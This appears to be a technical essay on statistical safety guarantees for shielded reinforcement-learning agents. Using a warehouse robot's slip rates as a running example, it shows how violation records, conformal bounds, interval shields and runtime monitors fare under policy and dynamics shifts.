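Let V(π, P) be the probability that a run contains an unsafe event when the agent follows policy π under transition law P. Let π₀ be the policy and P₀ the law at the time when the engineers collected their data. Four kinds of claim are common:

- Violation record: with confidence 1 − δ, V(π₀, P₀) ≤ b.
- Conformal error bound: with confidence 1 − δ, the model's error stays within r in at least a share 1 − α of new runs under π₀ and P₀.
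- Interval-shield guarantee: with confidence 1 − δ, V(π, P₀) ≤ p for every policy π that obeys the shield.
- Parametric guarantee: V(π, P) ≤ p for every law P in a stated family, and for either one policy or every policy that obeys the shield.

| Claim | After a covariate shift | After a dynamics change |
|---|---|---|
| Violation record | Void | Void |
| Conformal error bound | Void, unless the margin allows for the new policy | Void |
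| Interval-shield guarantee | Valid, but the shield may block more often | Void once the law leaves the intervals |
| Parametric guarantee | Valid if it covers every policy that obeys the shield | Valid within the family, with a more cautious shield; void outside it |

A void claim may still be true, but the data no longer support it. For example, if the robot's shortcut had been dry, the new policy would have been safer than the old one, but the old test record would not have shown this.

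The robot's violation record is 40 slips in 2,008 crossings, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.026 on its overall slip rate. The true rate is 0.104 in case one and 0.200 in case two, so it exceeds the bound under either shift. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, similarly point out that an autonomous vehicle's record of driving without failures applies to one context, which includes the vehicle's software and the road conditions. Short records are weak evidence even if nothing changes. If all 45 test episodes behind a safety figure in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* had been safe, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability would still be about 6.4%.

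A conformal bound limits a prediction error, so it becomes a safety claim only if the agent keeps a margin of that size. Its percentage can mean two things. Suppose engineers have 1,000 calibration runs and want the margin to cover 90% of new runs. The standard method sets the margin at the 901st smallest error. The 90% is an average over the calibration sets they might have collected, and almost half of those sets would give a margin that covers less than 90% of new runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make a stricter choice, the 939th smallest error, so that at least 95% of calibration sets give a margin that covers 90% or more.

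Neither version holds under a new policy unless the margin includes a term for the policy change. Prinster and colleagues also explain that conformal methods can give valid prediction sets for any fixed policy, but that the guarantee no longer holds if those sets, which depend on the calibration data, are used to select the policy.

Even switching on a shield can in effect change the policy. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a filter that hands control to a safe controller when a learned safety estimate, corrected for overconfidence, falls too low. The paper acknowledges that the filter may switch at different moments in deployment than it did when the calibration data were collected, which would violate the method's assumption.

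The interval-shield guarantee avoids the selection problem because it covers every permitted policy at once, including one that a learning algorithm picked because it looked good in the same data. A covariate shift towards the shortcut then only makes the robot creep more often. But the guarantee does not cover agents that sometimes bypass the shield, such as Brorholt and colleagues' agent, which explores blocked actions on some steps. It also does not cover an agent that trains with a shield and then runs without one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that removing a filter after training removes its protection at runtime.

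Parametric guarantees vary the most in what they cover. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, write transition probabilities as formulas with shared unknown parameters and use all the data to narrow those parameters down. If two aisles had the same tiles and therefore the same slip rate, 2,000 crossings of one would also be evidence about the other. The resulting estimates are much tighter than separate intervals, but they still describe a single unknown law. If someone polished only one aisle, the shared formula would be wrong.

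*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives a guarantee for one fixed policy across a range of possible dynamics. Its method trains the policy on one set of sampled environments, evaluates it on another, and bounds the risk that it performs below a stated level in a new environment from the same distribution. As a simplified example, suppose a policy passed a perfectly accurate test in each of 100 randomly chosen warehouses. Engineers could then be 95% confident that it would fail in at most about 3% of the warehouses in that population. This guarantee wouldn't apply to a policy that had kept learning after the test, or to one particular warehouse, such as one with a freshly polished floor.

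The theorem in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* concerns hidden parameters from a stated distribution. It limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the shield's margin, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how often the shield can choose a safe action. With δ = 0.02, as in the experiments, the limit is 2% if a safe action is always available, about 12% if ε is 0.1, and an uninformative 100% if ε is 1. The researchers state that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. A new policy could also upset the calibration that the theorem assumes. Feng and colleagues' proofs make a stronger promise. They hold for every policy that obeys the shield and every parameter value within the bounds, so wide bounds only make the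 train brake earlier.

### What "robust to distribution shift" leaves out

Researchers sometimes call a method robust to distribution shift after testing it only with altered physics, such as different friction or gravity. Wibowo and colleagues developed their taxonomy partly to show how little such a test covers. They divide a step of interaction into five components that can change: the initial state, the observation the agent receives, how the policy's program turns its calculations into actions, the transition dynamics, and the reward.

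They then changed one component at a time in a simulated 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a goal. DQN, A2C and PPO, three standard learning algorithms, each trained for 250 episodes before the change and 150 after it. The table shows the average success rate over five runs. The first row covers the last 50 episodes before the change, and the others cover all 150 episodes after it.

| Component | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
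|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Observation | The agent's view shifts by one cell in each direction | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Policy implementation | The program rounds the numbers it uses to choose actions | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| Transition dynamics | The obstacles start to move | 80% | 59% | 46% |
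| Reward | Moves, collisions and reaching the goal earn different amounts | 75% | 63% | 68% |

DQN coped much better with moving obstacles than with the shifted view, while PPO showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also combined performance and speed of recovery into a score between 0 and 1. DQN scored 0.84 to PPO's 0.39 with moving obstacles, but 0.53 to PPO's 0.73 with the shifted view, so a test of altered dynamics alone would have favoured DQN.

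These results support the researchers' conclusion that handling a change in one component does not establish that an agent can handle a change in another. They don't show which kind of change is most harmful in general, because the five changes may differ in strength. Scores also varied considerably between runs, and none of the agents had a shield. The researchers recommend that a robustness claim name the component, the particular change, and whether the change came before deployment or during operation. None of the 11 earlier studies they classify as examples tested a change in observations or policy implementation.

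Published benchmark results support the same conclusion. In one that Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse, a PPO agent controlling a simulated running robot lost 34% of its reward when the original researchers added noise to its actions, and 84% when they added noise with the same standard deviation to its observations. A shield could be just as sensitive to sensor errors. If a faulty location sensor reported "aisle" at the entrance to the shortcut, the interval shield would permit a fast crossing there even though neither floor had changed.

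The five components exclude ordinary policy updates, because Wibowo and colleagues define a shift by comparing two situations with the same policy parameters. They leave the gap between a fixed dataset and a learned policy's behaviour to future work. Their definition helps trace a change to its source, but a shield could pass a test of all five components and still fail in case one. A claim about a shield therefore also has to name the policies it covers and the data behind each permitted action.

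### What a quiet detector shows

A coverage detector checks whether the agent still visits familiar states and takes familiar actions. In case two, the robot uses the same routes in the same proportions as before, so the detector raises no alarm even though the slip rate in the aisle rises tenfold. The absence of an alarm is evidence only about the policy's behaviour, not about the floor.

An outcome test that has raised no alarm is better evidence, but it can still miss a change. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) studies monitors that raise an alarm when the true probabilities appear to lie outside a model's intervals. In that paper, a monitor is valid if its probability of ever raising a false alarm is below a chosen limit. This definition doesn't limit the probability of missing a change, so even a monitor that never raises an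 alarm is valid.

One of their examples is an agent in a windy corridor. In the model, each move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, wind raises this to 0.95 for moves right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves left. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, its average success rate is 0.75, the middle of the interval. A monitor that tracks only the average would therefore miss the wind, but one that takes direction into account could detect it. In tests on 23 environments, the researchers' monitors missed far fewer mismatches when they used features of this kind.

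This approach suits an interval shield because it tests the condition the guarantee depends on. The shield's upper bound on the aisle's slip rate is 0.064. To test that bound against a slip rate of 0.20, a monitor can multiply its total by 0.20/0.064 = 3.125 after each slip and by 0.80/0.936, or about 0.855, after each clean crossing. For any slip rate up to 0.064, the total does not grow on average, so it has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000. At a slip rate of 0.20, the total takes about 70 crossings to reach 1,000, 14 of which end in a slip. The earlier test against a rate of 0.02 needed only about 26 crossings, but it could also raise an alarm for a small change that leaves the guarantee intact.

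The new monitor can also miss changes that invalidate the guarantee, because its total grows on average only if the slip rate is above about 0.12. At a rate of 0.10, the guaranteed bound of 0.064 no longer holds, but the monitor will probably not raise an alarm. Kurečka and colleagues reduce this problem by spreading the stake over many different bets, which makes the monitor somewhat slower to detect any particular change.

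In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor a function that should not rise on average while a safety certificate is valid. They interpret an alarm from the monitor as evidence that the certificate has lost statistical support, not as a prediction of an accident. The certificate applies to one policy, so a new policy or new dynamics could set off the alarm. When they linked the monitors to a predefined intervention on a learned robot policy, the number of unsafe runs fell.

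### What the confidence level refers to

With probability at least 0.996, all the intervals for the robot's two routes contain the true slip rates. This means that at least one interval would miss the true rate in at most 0.4% of the datasets that the engineers might have collected from these floors. The probability accounts only for random variation in the recorded crossings, so it is not the chance that the robot will be safe tomorrow.

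The chance that the floors stay the same is a separate number, which the records don't contain. Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that someone polishes the aisle. The probability that nobody has polished it after 30 nights is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Recording more crossings could raise the 99.6%, but it would not change the 74%. To make a claim about next month, engineers need either an estimate of how often the floor changes or a monitor that detects a change so they can withdraw the claim.

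### Blaming the environment for missing data

After case one, investigators might report that the shortcut's floor had deteriorated. Engineers who believed this would probably repair the floor and leave the point-estimate shield unchanged. In a warehouse with a hundred such shortcuts, that shield leaves about six open by chance, so the robot would soon find another open shortcut.

The report would also wrongly imply that the shield's model was right until the floor changed. The shield's estimate for the shortcut was wrong from the first day, but the engineers couldn't have learned this from eight earlier crossings. They could accurately report only that the shield permitted fast crossings on very little evidence, and that the records do not show whether the floor used to be safer.

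### Whether total risk is enough

An operator could reasonably object that the total slip rate is the sensible measure, because a slip does the same harm to people in the warehouse whether a new policy or a new floor caused it. People who assess the safety of autonomous vehicles often take this view. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define risk as the probability of failure in a randomly chosen driving scenario, and they cite safety standards that encourage the use of operating experience as evidence.

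The total slip rate is the right measure for deciding whether the robot is too dangerous right now, but it isn't enough for the operator to decide what to do next. Case one and the milder polish produce the same total, 0.104, but closing the shortcut lowers it to 0.02 in case one and only to 0.103 after the polish.

The total also can't show whether an old record still applies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that drove through winter without a failure and will now drive in summer with the same software. Before they count the winter record, they ask how confident an assessor is that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, and the assessor is 90% confident. Under their other assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational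 Testing* (2020) used similar reasoning for a new version of a vehicle and for the same vehicle in a new environment.

So even when a method measures total risk, people using it have to judge what changed and whether the change made things worse, and they can be wrong. In case one, for example, the robot's learned model predicted fewer slips under the new policy, which would have supported a "no worse" judgement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not establish safe behaviour, and that finding the cause of a failure requires separating the possible causes. An operator can therefore set a target for total risk, but the engineers still need to state the conditions under which the robot will meet it.

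### A model claim for the robot

For the robot with an interval shield, a complete claim could read, "With at least 99.6% confidence in the recorded data, every fast crossing the shield permits has a slip probability of at most 0.064 under these conditions."

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Policy class | Every policy that obeys the shield, including one that is still learning. The robot never makes a blocked crossing in order to explore. |
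| Law | The slip rates at the time of recording, or any others within the intervals. Wheels, loads and forklift traffic stay as they were in the records, and the location sensor works. |
| Coverage | 2,000 fast crossings of the aisle, which is open, and eight of the shortcut, which is closed to fast crossings. |
| Monitor | A test of aisle crossings against the bound of 0.064, which restarts every morning and has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day. It detects a slip rate of 0.20 after about 70 crossings from a fresh start, but may miss rates below about 0.12. |
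| Response | After an alarm, the robot creeps on both routes. Engineers set aside the old aisle records and reopen the aisle only after enough new crossings under supervision. |

In case one, the claim stays valid. The new policy selects fast crossings of the shortcut 30% of the time, but the shield makes the robot creep instead, so the overall slip rate is 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014. Traffic is slower as a result.

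In case two, the claim stops holding as soon as someone polishes the aisle, but the robot keeps crossing fast until the monitor goes off. If the polishing happens overnight, the monitor goes off after about 70 crossings and 14 slips. The response works because the robot can slow to a creep at any time. For a faster machine, the restriction would have to begin while the machine could still stop safely. *Who Improves the Robot?* sets this condition for runtime safeguards in general, and also warns against raising the alarm threshold just to reduce interruptions, because this can hide a decline in safety.

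An operator who can't accept 14 slips would need to change the claim before deployment. The engineers could use the faster test and tolerate alarms for harmless changes, or make the robot move slowly after every cleaning until supervised crossings show the aisle is still safe.
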